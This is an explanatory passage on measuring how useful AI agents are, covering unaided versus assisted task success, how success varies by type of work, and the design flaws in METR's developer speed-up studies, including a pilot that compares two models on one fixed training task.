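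Counting only unaided success may also underrate how useful the agents are. According to The Rundown AI, an earlier OpenAI report found that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. If the same was true in October, agents that finished 35 tasks in 100 alone would have finished more than 70 in total with some help. However, OpenAI's earlier charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so its success rates could be too high or too low. The unaided figure matters more to a company deciding whether to replace researchers, while the assisted figure matters more to one deciding whether to give its researchers agents.

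Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The odds of success were about 11 times as high for monitoring. In October, the odds were only 37% lower for tasks in the longer band than for those in the shorter one. Monitoring tasks may have been shorter, which would explain part of their higher success rate.

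Research on hiring seems to apply best here. Sackett and colleagues found that tests designed for a particular job generally predict performance better than tests of general traits, and agents' abilities appear to vary at least as much from job to job as people's do. An employer who wants an agent to monitor training runs should test it on monitoring. A single score for research ability would understate the agent's ability to monitor runs and overstate its ability to work on serving code.

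### Whether AI makes developers faster

A model's test scores may not predict whether it helps a skilled person work faster, since that person might benefit from a model that completes few tasks alone or lose time to plausible mistakes from one that passes many tests. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task, so any consistent difference in working time was due to the AI. Models from early 2025 slowed the developers down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from that period, had a time horizon of about an hour, so the ability to finish an hour-long test task didn't guarantee any benefit to experts working on code they knew.

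In February 2026, METR reported data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up, but it no longer trusts the method. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to make the work much faster and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. If she withholds those five, the study will find no effect, although AI could have saved her two and a half hours out of ten. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its data show.

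Developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If a developer used to finish one task an hour and now works on three at once and finishes them all in 90 minutes, each task takes 50% longer. But she used to finish only one and a half tasks in that time, so she is twice as productive. In a study that timed each task separately, AI would appear to have slowed her down.

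METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of withheld tasks. All participants worked on speeding up the same model-training script, with help from either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, assigned at random. The eight-hour limit counted only active working time, which allows for agents that keep running while a person does something else. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

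Participants in such a study have no reason to withhold work, because all of them can use AI. But with nobody working alone for comparison, the pilot can't show how much either model helps. It measures the difference between two models when real users work with them, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to pay for the newer one. The pilot used only one task, though, so the factor of 1.8 may reflect how well that task suits Fable 5. Users can also see at once from the script's running time whether a change has worked, whereas a researcher choosing which experiment to run may wait weeks to find out.
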